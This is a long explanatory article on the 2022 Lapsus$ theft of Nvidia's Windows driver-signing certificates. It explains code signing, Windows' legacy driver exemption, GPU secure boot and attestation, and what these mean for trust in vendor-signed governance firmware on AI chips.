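# The 2022 theft of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and trust in vendor-signed governance firmware

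## What does a code signature prove, and how does a chip decide which firmware to run?

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) do much of the world's AI computing, and leaked two of its code-signing certificates. Other people then used them to sign malware that Windows computers could accept as Nvidia's own software. The theft also matters for AI policy because some proposals for verifying compliance with AI rules would install new firmware, the low-level code that starts and runs a chip, on processors already in data centres. Those processors run only firmware signed by the vendor, the company that designs and sells the chip. Windows drivers and chip firmware both rely on digital signatures, but with different keys and different checks.

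### Fingerprints and signatures

A digital signature begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one, so the number serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The SHA-256 fingerprint of a file containing only the five letters "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes one byte of the file, and the fingerprint then begins 185f8db3.

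To sign a file, the publisher needs a matched pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret, while the public key lets anyone check them. RSA, one of the standard methods, works with remainders. Suppose the public key is the pair 85 and 3, and the private key is 43. To keep the numbers small, this example uses only the first two digits of the fingerprint of "hello", 2c, which is 44 in decimal. The publisher raises 44 to the 43rd power, divides by 85 and sends the remainder, 54, with the file as its signature. The recipient raises 54 to the third power, divides by 85 and gets a remainder of 44. The recipient also hashes the file that arrived and compares the two numbers. If the file is still "hello", its fingerprint is 44 and the check passes. If somebody changed it to "Hello" on the way, its fingerprint is 24 (18 in hexadecimal) and the check fails.

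To make the altered file pass, an attacker needs a new signature that yields 24, and producing one requires the private key. The toy private key is easy to find. Since 85 is 5 times 17, the attacker multiplies 4 by 16 to get 64, then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when tripled and divided by 64, such as 43. Real keys are long enough that nobody can find the two factors, so an attacker does better to steal the private key than to calculate it. The Linux kernel documentation, in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, lists a 3,072-bit RSA key and a 384-bit fingerprint for one stage of start-up on Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs. Real systems also sign the whole fingerprint, with some extra formatting around it.

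### Certificates, expiry and revocation

The arithmetic ties a file to a public key, but it doesn't show which company holds that key, because an impostor can generate a key pair and put any name on it. On ordinary computers, a certificate authority confirms who the signer is and binds the signer's public key to a code-signing certificate, according to *Code Signing* (2016), a paper from CASC, an industry group of such authorities. In the process described by *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, the signer generates the key pair on a well-protected device and sends the public key to the authority, without ever needing to share the private key. The authority then checks the signer's identity and returns a signed certificate.

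The certificate is itself signed, so the computer must also check the authority's signature, and perhaps a higher authority's. The chain ends at a certificate that the maker of the operating system has already put on the computer. Cooper and colleagues call this a trust anchor and point out that its trustworthiness depends on how people install, store and manage it. They add that if a signer uses no authority, the public key has to reach the checking device by some other trusted route. For example, a chip can leave the factory with the key already in its hardware.

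Certificates expire, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful. But software often outlives its certificate, and a driver should not stop working because a date has passed. Publishers therefore send the signature to a timestamp authority, which adds its own signed record of the time, so that a computer can check whether the certificate was valid on the day of signing. This also hinders thieves, because an honest timestamp authority will record the current date for anyone who signs with an expired certificate's key. Windows, however, makes an exception for some old driver certificates, and in 2022 that exception helped the people who had Nvidia's stolen keys.

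If a publisher discovers a theft before the certificate expires, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, which tells devices to stop accepting it. The authority does this by publishing a list of revoked certificates or answering queries online. A revocation can carry a date, so that software with an earlier timestamp keeps working. Revocation works only if the device receives it and acts on it. Nertney (2023) acknowledges in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an Nvidia white paper, that machines without a network connection may have to use outdated revocation data.

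### What a valid signature leaves open

According to Cooper and colleagues, code signing lets the recipient confirm that nobody has modified the code and identify who controlled it when it was signed. The first follows from the mathematics, but the second also requires that only the publisher could use the private key. In the toy example, the signature on "hello" is 54 whether the publisher or a thief did the multiplication. Strictly, a valid signature proves only that someone who could use the private key signed this exact file.

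The NIST bulletin lists several ways that code can get a valid signature in a company's name without the company intending it. A thief may copy the private key. A certificate authority may issue a certificate in the company's name to somebody else. An employee, or an intruder on the company's network, may submit malicious code to the real signing system, which then signs it as usual, without anyone stealing a key. The bulletin recommends strict control over who can submit code, and says that some systems may need two or more trusted people to approve each signature. These measures make misuse less likely, but the recipient can't tell from a valid signature whether the company followed its own procedure.

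A signature also doesn't show that the code is free of flaws. A company can sign a program in good faith and find a serious vulnerability in it a month later, and the signature on the flawed version will still be valid.

### How a chip checks its firmware

Secure boot checks the firmware's signature each time a chip starts, so that the chip runs only firmware signed with an approved key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of ways to monitor AI chips, treat this as the main security advantage of firmware over software. A computer's owner can easily modify or replace ordinary software, but cannot install firmware on a chip with secure boot unless the manufacturer has signed it.

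The process needs a starting point that nothing else has to check. Designers put a small program in memory that nobody can rewrite, and they fix the vendor's public key, or a much shorter fingerprint of it, in the hardware. NVIDIA says its BlueField devices, which process network traffic in servers, store the fingerprint in electronic fuses, tiny links that a factory can burn once and nobody can restore. When firmware arrives with a public key, the device can hash that key, compare the result with the fingerprint in its fuses, and use the key to check the firmware only if the two match. Without this comparison, an attacker could supply their own key and a matching signature.

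On the H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre GPU that belongs to the company's Hopper generation, the starting point is a dedicated security processor that runs from read-only memory as soon as the power comes on. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, pieced together what follows:

1. The read-only program checks the security processor's own firmware. Where the board also carries a separate security controller made by Microchip, that controller checks the same firmware independently.
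2. Nvidia's driver, on the host computer, sends the security processor a message with the location of the next piece of firmware, its fingerprint, a public key and a signature.
3. The security processor copies that firmware, verifies the signature and lets the code run.
4. The newly started code loads the much larger firmware that manages the GPU, checks it in turn, and starts it.

Each stage verifies the next, so engineers call the sequence a chain of trust. Nertney adds that once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

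Much of this account is based on observing the GPU from outside, because the code inside it is closed. Nvidia publishes its driver's source code, and the researchers could follow the messages the driver sends. They report that the exact order in which some internal processors start remains unclear. The Linux kernel documentation lists the public key that the driver supplies in the second step, but not the stored value the key must match. Nvidia states that the H100 runs only Nvidia-signed firmware, which is consistent with what the researchers observed.

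### Why old firmware is a problem

If Nvidia finds a security hole in a signed release and fixes it in the next one, the older release still has a genuine signature, so an attacker can load it on purpose. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this. NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting*, a guide to the company's version of the technique for its DRIVE vehicle computers, explains that the chip compares the firmware's version with a number stored in a fuse and stops the start-up if the version is too old. Burning a fuse is irreversible, so the number can only rise.

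Rollback protection works only if someone raises the counter. Suppose a chip's counter permits version 5 and later, version 6 has a flaw, and version 7 fixes it. An owner who installs version 7 but leaves the counter at 5 can still go back to version 6. Petrie (2024) proposes restricting chips through their firmware in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, and concludes that one flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out. The danger is greater when the firmware is meant to restrict the owner, who can then avoid the restriction by installing any earlier signed release that the counter still permits, even one without a flaw. Petrie therefore wants owners to raise the counter when they first install the new firmware, and wants evidence afterwards that they did.

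Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists rollback protection among the chip's features. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, rolling back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported" for customers who use the company's Secure AI features on its Hopper server boards. The wording does not make clear whether a fuse blocks the older firmware or Nvidia simply will not help customers who try to install it.

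### How a chip reports what it is running

Secure boot happens inside the chip, so someone elsewhere cannot observe it. An earlier version of the IBM and Ohio State study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), notes that secure boot also cannot guarantee that firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that the vendor has not revoked it. Attestation is meant to address these problems. The chip produces a signed report about its identity and the firmware it is running, and someone elsewhere checks the report before relying on the chip.

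The H100 supports this as part of confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's data from whoever operates the server. The customer's software sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU includes in its report so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains measurements, which are fingerprints of firmware and settings. The GPU signs the whole report, and the customer's side checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state, even if all its firmware has valid signatures.

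The report is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it, so that key must belong to only one chip. Nertney writes that Nvidia burns a unique private identity key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. The chip signs reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at each full reset. According to Gu and colleagues, it derives this key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and further certificates link the identity key to a certificate that belongs to Nvidia. An outsider who accepts a report is therefore also accepting Nvidia's word that it made the chip and kept no copy of its secret.

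### Four kinds of key

In discussions of the 2022 theft and of AI chips, "key" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. Three of the four kinds below exist today. The fourth is part of offline licensing, a proposed scheme in which a chip stops working unless it holds a signed, unused licence for more computation.

| Key | Who holds the private half | What a signature vouches for | Who or what checks it |
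|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-signing key, with its certificate | The vendor | This Windows driver comes from the named company | Windows |
| Firmware key | The vendor | The vendor approves this firmware for this type of chip | The chip, at start-up |
| Device attestation key | The individual chip | This report comes from this chip, which is running the firmware described | Whoever asks for the report |
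| Regulator's licence key (proposed) | One or more regulators | This chip may do a stated amount of further computation | Firmware on the chip |

Obtaining one of these private keys does not give a person any of the others. Someone with a company's driver-signing key can sign a Windows program in the company's name, but a chip will reject that person's firmware if the company signs firmware with a different key. A leaked attestation key affects only the chip it belongs to, while a leaked firmware key may affect every chip of a model.

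The regulator's key and the manufacturer's key are separate, but trust in the first may depend on the second. In Petrie's design, the firmware would contain the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature would protect the firmware from alteration. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key could then sign a version with a different key in place of the regulator's, or with no licence check.

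Parties to an agreement on AI would need a way to show one another that they were complying. Chips are an obvious thing to check, because advanced AI development takes large numbers of them and few companies make them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with new verification hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer began the work. They count firmware and software changes as the fastest to deploy, which is why some proposals would use governance firmware on chips already installed. This firmware measures, reports or limits how a chip is used.

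## What was stolen from Nvidia in 2022, and why could it still sign malware?

Nvidia learned of the intrusion on Wednesday 23 February 2022. The news became public two days later, when *The Telegraph* reported that an attack might have "completely compromised" the company's internal systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2022), Nvidia at first confirmed only that it was investigating an incident and that its business continued uninterrupted. Russia had invaded Ukraine the day before the *Telegraph* report, and the United States was watching for cyberattacks spilling over from the war, but Nvidia later said it had no evidence of a link.

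According to SiliconANGLE (2022), Lapsus$ first claimed the theft on 24 February. MSSP Alert's *Nvidia cyberattack timeline and recovery updates* (2022) reports that the group apparently posted staff passwords on 26 February and began leaking company data two days later. On 1 March, Nvidia confirmed that an intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun to leak them online. It said it had strengthened its network's defences, hired incident-response specialists and notified law enforcement. It did not name the intruder or say how much data was lost.

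### Confirmed facts and the group's claims

Lapsus$ said it had taken about one terabyte of data, including details of unreleased products, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach, proprietary data leaked online* (2022). That figure comes from the group alone. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that 20 gigabytes were published, about 2% of the claimed total. The evidence for that portion is much better because outsiders could examine the files.

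Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their accounts appear in known leaks, added the stolen Nvidia credentials on 2 March and counted 71,300 accounts. Its entry, *NVIDIA Data Breach* (2022), lists the exposed data as email addresses and password hashes. A password hash is a value computed from the password. A thief cannot read the password from the hash, but can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Other hackers cracked many of the Nvidia hashes this way and shared the results. Nvidia made its staff change their passwords.

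Several outlets called the intrusion a ransomware attack, in which the attacker encrypts the victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. According to techyes' *Nvidia incident alleged cyberattack february 2022*, Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the incident who described a minor ransomware attack. Vumetric's *Nvidia's Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022) also called it ransomware. Nvidia said it had "no evidence of ransomware being deployed", which is not quite a denial, though Cybersecurity Dive paraphrased it as one. SiliconANGLE also found no proof of ransomware and described the incident as data theft and extortion. It added that Lapsus$ had used ransomware against the Portuguese media company Impresa in January, which may be why reporters expected it here.

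Lapsus$ also accused Nvidia of retaliating by breaking into one of the group's machines and infecting it with ransomware. According to TechTarget, the group said the machine held the stolen files but that it had already backed them up. Nvidia did not comment, and the accusation is unconfirmed.

Lapsus$ made unusual demands for an extortion group. It first wanted Nvidia to remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming cards. Then, on 1 March, it told the company to make its graphics drivers open source. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) gives the deadline as Friday 4 March, after which the group would publish everything it had. ITPro heard little more from the group about Nvidia after the deadline, and by then Lapsus$ had announced a leak of Samsung's source code.

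### Who broke in, and how the group worked

British police made arrests in the Lapsus$ case, which a London jury heard in 2023, although early reports had placed the group in Latin America. Manager Magazin's *Nvidia, Revolut, Uber, Rockstar Games* describes a gang of perhaps eight to ten young people from Britain and apparently also Brazil, who wanted money as well as fame and fun. According to SC Media's *Teen Lapsus$ hackers found guilty of high-profile cyberattacks*, police arrested two of them in January 2022, and the pair took part in the Nvidia intrusion the following month.

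The clearest court finding about Nvidia is against Thalha Jubair, who was 17 at the time of the trial. The jury found him guilty of hacking the company and threatening to release its intellectual property, according to *British hacker who leaked Grand Theft Auto VI footage*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Doctors had found Arion Kurtaj, the group's best-known member, unfit to stand trial, so the 2023 jury decided only whether he had carried out the acts, and found that he had. He spent two years under a hospital order. Help Net Security's *GTA 6 hacker sentenced to seven years and released the same day* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to six charges on 16 November 2026 and received a seven-year sentence a week later. Press accounts of that plea mention the game developer Rockstar, the telecoms provider BT/EE, Revolut and Uber, but not Nvidia, whereas SC Media attributes the Nvidia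 hack to both teenagers.

The fullest public account of the group's methods is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The US government set up the Board, with members from government and industry, to study major cyber incidents. It heard from nearly 40 organizations and individuals and consulted about 130 public sources, though some known victims declined to take part. It concluded that Lapsus$ had broken into some of the world's best-defended companies without using the previously unknown software flaws often seen in major attacks.

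Lapsus$ mostly targeted people and their logins. It bought working passwords from criminal markets and tricked employees into giving it access. In several cases, attackers hijacked an employee's phone number to intercept the one-time codes meant to stop anyone who had only a password. They also got in through outside contractors, and according to the Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024), Lapsus$ often used access to one victim to reach another. Some attempts failed, and organizations did better if they used app-based or token-based login checks or quickly noticed suspicious account activity. The Board's main recommendation was to replace codes sent by text message or voice call with login methods that phishing cannot defeat.

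These findings describe attacks on dozens of organizations, so they can't establish how the group got into Nvidia, but they do make it unlikely that the intruders needed unusual methods. They also matter for how a company stores signing keys, because a private key that can be copied with the right employee's login is only as safe as that login.

### The two certificates and what people signed with them

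The published files included two code-signing certificates in the name of NVIDIA Corporation. On 8 March, Nvidia updated its *Security Notice* (2022) to identify the certificates, which it described as "reported to be leaked" and expired. It warned that criminals might use them to make malicious code look like Nvidia's, and advised customers not to trust software signed with expired certificates.

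The leak must have included Nvidia's private keys in usable form, as well as the certificates described in press reports, because outsiders were making new signatures. They could not have done this with a certificate alone, which is not secret, since every signed driver normally carries a copy.

The misuse began almost at once. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reports that the first signed samples turned up one day after the leak. On Friday 4 March the security researcher Bill Demirkapi drew attention to the certificates. A few hours later another researcher, Florian Roth, posted links to signed malware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. The links led to VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and have many antivirus products scan it. Researchers found the following kinds of files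 there:

- Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory.
- Cobalt Strike beacons, the implants of a commercial product for simulating attacks, which criminals also use.
- Backdoors and remote access trojans, which let an outsider control the machine. TechPowerUp's *Malware On the Prowl Using Stolen NVIDIA Code Signing Certificates* (2022) identifies one as a variant of a trojan called Quasar.
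- Programs that use the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.
- KDU, which Tom's Hardware describes as a rootkit, a type of malware that hides deep in the operating system.

The VirusTotal samples are strong evidence that people outside Nvidia were signing files with its keys, but weaker evidence of harm, because an upload shows only that somebody had the file. The uploader could be a victim, an antivirus company, or a criminal checking whether scanners would detect it. Some reports said the signed malware was already spreading, but the evidence they cited was mostly these samples. ThreatDown points out that a signature does not stop security software from recognizing malware, and the scanners on VirusTotal were flagging these files.

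The signature helped some files more than others. It mattered far more for drivers, because Windows requires a signature before it will load a driver into its core. Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike beacons usually run as ordinary programs, many of which Windows will run unsigned. For these, Nvidia's name was mainly a disguise that might reassure a user or get past a security product that is less strict with known publishers.

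### Why expired certificates still worked

The kernel is the core of Windows and controls memory, hardware and every other program. Part of a graphics driver has to run inside it. Malicious code that gets in as a driver can interfere with almost anything on the machine, including the security software, so Microsoft has long been stricter about who may sign kernel drivers.

From the early 2000s, Windows relied on a system called cross-signing. A hardware company bought a certificate from an approved certificate authority and signed its own drivers, and Windows accepted them because Microsoft had vouched for the authority. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, a Microsoft announcement, Waxman (2026) writes that the authorities vetted companies to varying degrees, nobody checked whether the drivers were safe, and each company had to protect its own private keys. Waxman writes that this led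 to abuse and stolen credentials.

In April 2015, years before the Nvidia theft, Microsoft (2015) announced that new kernel drivers for Windows 10 would have to be submitted through its online portal, where Microsoft would sign them. One stated reason was to limit the risk of publishers' signing keys being lost or stolen. Under that system, a thief with a hardware company's key can't simply sign a kernel driver and expect Windows to load it, because the driver needs Microsoft's signature.

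However, Microsoft made an exemption to give hardware companies time to adjust. In answers published by OSR (2015), a company that trains and advises driver developers, Microsoft explained that drivers signed the old way would keep working if their certificate was issued before Windows 10 was released on 29 July 2015. The exemption was on by default, but administrators could turn it off.

Enforcement began the following year with version 1607 of Windows 10. Microsoft (2016) explained that the new rule applied only to fresh installations with the PC's secure boot switched on. The company's *Driver Signing Policy* permits a cross-signed driver if any one of these is true:

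1. The PC was upgraded to version 1607 from an earlier release of Windows.
2. Secure boot is off.
3. The driver's certificate dates from before 29 July 2015 and leads back to a certificate authority that Microsoft supports.

The third condition depends on when the authority issued the certificate, not when someone used the key, which is why the stolen keys were still useful.

In March 2022, a Windows PC would treat a driver that a thief had just signed with Nvidia's stolen private key like one Nvidia had signed with the same key in 2012 for an old graphics card. Both drivers would carry the same 2011 certificate, and both signatures would pass the mathematical check. A trusted timestamp could show that one signature was ten years older, but ITPro, citing Demirkapi, reports that Windows did not require timestamps for certificates issued before the cut-off, even if they had expired.

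According to ThreatDown, Microsoft has always made some allowance of this kind, because a computer may not work properly without its drivers. That is sensible as long as only the publisher has the key, but it is harder to justify when the key to an expired certificate has leaked, because nobody has a legitimate need to sign anything new with that certificate.

### Whether both certificates qualified

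Press accounts disagreed about whether Windows would accept both certificates. ThreatDown and ITPro said it would. *The Register*, as summarized in Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022), said the exemption covered the certificate that expired in 2014, but that the other had "expired after the cut-off date". Tom's Hardware also called the 2014 certificate the more problematic of the two and said that all the malware seen so far had used it.

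Nvidia's notice contains the dates that settle the question.

| Certificate | Valid from | Valid until | Time between issue and the cut-off of 29 July 2015 | Covered by the exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued 2011 | 1 September 2011 | 1 September 2014 | Nearly four years | Yes |
| Issued 2015 | 27 July 2015 | 26 July 2018 | Two days | Yes |

*The Register* compared the cut-off with the 2015 certificate's expiry date, which was after 29 July 2015. But Microsoft's rule concerns the date of issue, and the certificate was issued two days before the cut-off. A certificate carries no separate issue date, so a computer can check only its "valid from" date. The rule also requires a supported certificate authority. The same VeriSign authority issued both certificates, so if the 2011 certificate met that requirement, the 2015 one did too.

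People may have used the 2011 certificate more. Tom's Hardware says they did, while TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022) refers to samples using at least two Nvidia certificates. On an upgraded PC, or one with secure boot off, Windows permitted cross-signed drivers regardless of the certificate's issue date.

### Why revocation was awkward, and what administrators could do

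Certificate authorities usually respond to a stolen key by revoking its certificate, but ThreatDown explains that they normally do so only if the theft occurs before the certificate expires. After that, expiry is supposed to make revocation unnecessary, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with Nvidia's expired certificates.

A revocation would also have had to reach each computer, which in practice meant Microsoft distributing it through Windows updates. ThreatDown, HotHardware and Tom's Hardware all warned that this could block genuine Nvidia drivers, which carry the same certificates as the malware. Some people still depended on those drivers for old graphics cards, for which Nvidia might no longer be releasing new drivers.

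Revoking the certificates from a set date would have spared only older drivers with a trusted timestamp, because an old driver without one can't be distinguished from a new forgery. Microsoft therefore had to weigh the harm from malware against that of disabling working hardware, and security specialists disagreed about how quickly it would act. Alexis Vanden Eijnde of Prism Infosec told ITPro that Microsoft should soon add the certificates to its revocation list, while ThreatDown thought it might be reluctant.

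In the meantime, administrators had several options:

- David Weston, Microsoft's vice president for operating system security, published guidance on using Windows Defender Application Control, a feature that lets an organization decide which drivers its computers may load. An administrator could permit particular Nvidia drivers and refuse the rest.
- Florian Roth wrote a detection rule that searches a network for files signed with either certificate. It finds suspicious files but does not stop them from running.
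- ThreatDown advised people to download Nvidia drivers only from Nvidia's own website and to check that the signature's certificate had not expired.

These measures did little for ordinary users. TechRadar's *Stolen Nvidia code signing certificates used to sign off malware* quotes *BleepingComputer*, which said that using application control policies was "not an easy task, especially for non-IT Windows users". The option to turn off the exemption had existed since 2015, but users had to know about it, and the old drivers were exempt by default.

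### How far Microsoft has since closed the exemption

Microsoft was already phasing out the old signing system when Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia. In August 2019 it had announced that it would stop supporting cross-signed certificates for kernel drivers, according to *Kernel Mode*, a notice from the certificate authority DigiCert to its customers. Most of the cross-signed certificates expired in 2021, and Microsoft's *Deprecation of software publisher certificates and commercial release certificates* confirms that the company is now the only provider of production signatures for kernel drivers. By February 2022, honest publishers had to get new kernel drivers signed by Microsoft, but the holders of Nvidia's stolen keys did not, because Windows still trusted the old certificates.

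In March 2026, Waxman announced that Windows would no longer trust cross-signed drivers by default, starting with the April update. The change covers Windows Server 2025 and three releases of Windows 11 (24H2, 25H2 and 26H1), and later versions will have it from the start. Windows now loads a kernel driver only if Microsoft has tested and signed it or if it appears on a list of older drivers with good reputations. Microsoft compiled that list from two years of data on which drivers people's computers load. Waxman cites the theft of publishers' credentials as one of the problems with the old system, but does not mention Nvidia.

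AI chips mostly run in data centres, so the rules for Windows Server matter here. In 2015, after talking to a Microsoft engineer, OSR reported that the next version of Windows Server would not have the exemption. But Waxman includes Windows Server 2025 among the systems that the new policy changes, which suggests that servers had kept some trust in cross-signed drivers.

Under Microsoft's change, each computer begins in an evaluation mode, during which Windows records the drivers it would have blocked but still loads them. Enforcement begins after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on a server), if no such driver has appeared. If one does, the count goes back to zero. This avoids disabling a printer or graphics card that somebody relies on. But according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, a computer that keeps loading an unlisted old driver stays in evaluation mode, so Windows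 also keeps loading other drivers of the same kind, whoever signed them.

The list of exceptions, which Microsoft says names "specific drivers and publishers", also matters. An entry for a driver file admits only that file, but if Windows recognizes publishers by their certificates, an entry for a publisher would also admit anything a thief signed with the matching key. Waxman does not publish the entries, so an outsider cannot tell from his announcement how the list treats Nvidia's two old certificates.

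The new policy may stop some old hardware from working if its maker no longer releases updates, according to Techzine's *Microsoft is blocking legacy Windows drivers*. Organizations can approve their own internal drivers, but only on computers whose secure boot keys they control. Waxman's list of systems does not include Windows 10 or earlier releases of Windows 11, so the exemption may still apply there. The policy also covers only kernel drivers, so it does not affect ordinary programs such as Mimikatz that are signed with Nvidia's stolen keys.

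## Did the theft reach the keys that control Nvidia's chips?

There seems to be no public report that Lapsus$ took a key for signing GPU firmware. The private keys known to have leaked belonged to two Nvidia driver certificates, which Windows checks but the GPU does not. This doesn't prove that the firmware keys were safe, because Nvidia has published little about how it guards them, and outsiders have seen only a small part of what the group claimed to have stolen.

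### Windows and the GPU check different keys

Nvidia's GPUs have required Nvidia-signed firmware since the second version of its Maxwell design, which dates from 2014, according to a report by the Linux news site LWN on a talk by the graphics developer Dave Airlie. He said the change made it hard to develop nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia cards, whose developers cannot sign firmware themselves.

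An attacker in March 2022 could have used one of the stolen keys to sign a malicious graphics driver. Windows might have loaded the driver into its kernel, and the driver could then have sent altered firmware to the GPU. But the GPU would have checked that firmware against Nvidia's firmware key and would not have run it. The stolen certificates would have made no difference on a Linux server, because Linux does not follow Microsoft's rules about drivers.

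Someone with a stolen firmware key would have little use for the certificates. A server's owner can already choose which driver it runs, so only the GPU's own check of its firmware restrains the owner. Governance firmware would also depend on that check.

### What the public record shows

Nvidia gave investors a fuller account of the intrusion in its annual report to the US securities regulator, *Form 10-K* (2022), filed on 18 March 2022 and hosted by Equibles. Nvidia wrote that the intruders obtained network credentials and then, "through deception", a way past its two-factor login checks. They took proprietary information, "including NVIDIA source code", and leaked some of it. Nvidia replaced all its network credentials and analysed what the intruders had copied, but the filing does not give the results.

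The passage mentions no signing keys. This is only weak evidence that the firmware keys were safe, because the passage also omits the two driver certificates, which Nvidia had listed in its security notice ten days earlier.

Lapsus$ described its first release as source code and secret data from Nvidia's GPU driver, "Falcon, LHR, and such", according to Vumetric's *Hackers to NVIDIA* (2022). Falcon is a type of small control processor in Nvidia's GPUs that also handles security, and LHR is Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. The group also claimed to have schematics, firmware and "everything about falcon", Digital Trends reported. It did not mention a firmware key in any of these descriptions, although it was trying to extort money and had reason to advertise one.

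People who opened the published files reported similar contents. *Nvidia Hacked*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter article from 3 March 2022, lists driver source code, including code for data-centre and AI GPUs, and simulation and configuration files for the then-upcoming Hopper generation. AleksandarK reports in *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware* that the archive unpacked to more than 400,000 files, mostly source code.

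An anonymous commenter on that article said they had found the application Nvidia used for signing. When asked whether the files also held the keys for signing a card's start-up firmware, the commenter said they doubted it but had not "looked too closely". This is weak evidence, and it concerns only the files that Lapsus$ published.

There seem to be no reports of modified firmware with valid signatures after the leak, which is somewhat better evidence that the published files did not contain a working firmware key. Miners and hobbyists badly wanted to modify Nvidia's firmware, and signed malware appeared within days of the certificates leaking, so if the files had contained such a key, someone would probably have used it. The argument is weaker for the unpublished files, because a thief holding a valuable key could sell it privately or keep it.

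Nvidia had not yet launched the H100 when Lapsus$ broke in. It is not publicly known whether the company had already created that chip's firmware keys, or whether any of them also protect older chips.

### What Nvidia has published about protecting its firmware

NVIDIA says in a developer article on the H100 that its data-centre GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100, and that later generations added more protections. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's electronics to make it skip a check. Hopper added a root of trust on the GPU itself and the measurements that appear in attestation reports.

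Nvidia says the V100's protection used AES, in which the same secret key both creates and checks an authentication code. The chip must therefore contain the key or be able to derive it, so a thief could try to extract it from a chip instead of stealing it from Nvidia. The RSA signatures that the Linux kernel documentation lists for recent GPUs avoid this problem because the chip needs only the public key.

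Many H100 boards also carry a security chip outside the GPU, a Microchip part that Nvidia calls the CEC. According to the Nvidia product brief that Petrie quotes, the CEC checks the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before letting the GPU start from that memory. Nvidia lists the chip's functions as code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation (making the chip stop accepting a particular signing key).

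After a key theft, revocation is the most important protection, because rollback protection would do little against someone with the firmware key, who could sign malicious firmware with any version number.

Not every Nvidia board has the external chip. During a supply shortage, Nvidia began selling versions of the A100 80GB PCIe and five other Ampere cards without it, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, an undated customer notice. These versions still have secure boot and rollback protection but lack firmware attestation and key revocation. Nvidia expected the GPU's built-in protection to be enough for most customers. That may be true for customers who trust Nvidia's key, but a verifier would want to know which version was installed, because a card without key revocation may have no way to reject a stolen key.

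The notice does not cover the H100, and Nvidia's H100 briefs list secure boot through the CEC as a supported feature. But a participant in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* described the H100's chain of trust as starting with the external chip "if present". The comment does not establish whether Nvidia sells H100 boards without the chip, or whether such a board could still revoke a key.

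All these features concern what happens on the chip. They are only as good as the secrecy of the key that Nvidia keeps elsewhere, and the company discloses much less about that. Outsiders do not know:

- whether the firmware keys stay inside dedicated hardware that never releases them, or exist as files that somebody could copy;
- how many employees can have firmware signed, and whether a second person must approve;
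- whether one key covers several products or generations;
- whether the network that Lapsus$ entered had any connection to the signing system.

Nvidia's corporate responsibility report for the financial year of the theft describes monthly executive security reviews, simulated attacks, and quarterly phishing tests for staff. Its sections on cybersecurity and product security do not mention how the company stores signing keys or who can use them. Nvidia's February 2026 annual filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *NVIDIA CORP 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), also describes its security only in general terms. Anyone relying on the keys therefore has to take Nvidia's practice on trust. This omission is not a sign of poor practice, since companies often keep such details private to avoid helping attackers.

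### How leaked source code can help an attacker

Source code shows how firmware works, but it does not let anyone sign a changed version. A thief with the code could delete a security check and build new firmware, but the GPU would reject it for lack of a valid signature. Nvidia now publishes much of its driver's source code without giving anyone else the ability to sign as Nvidia.

However, an attacker who can read the code can look for mistakes in it. Suppose a signed release mishandles an unusually long message from the driver. An attacker who spots this in the source could send such a message and take control of the firmware while it runs, without altering the file or needing a key. Researchers can find the same flaw without the source, but it usually takes longer. Schematics could also help with physical attacks by showing where on the chip a particular check takes place.

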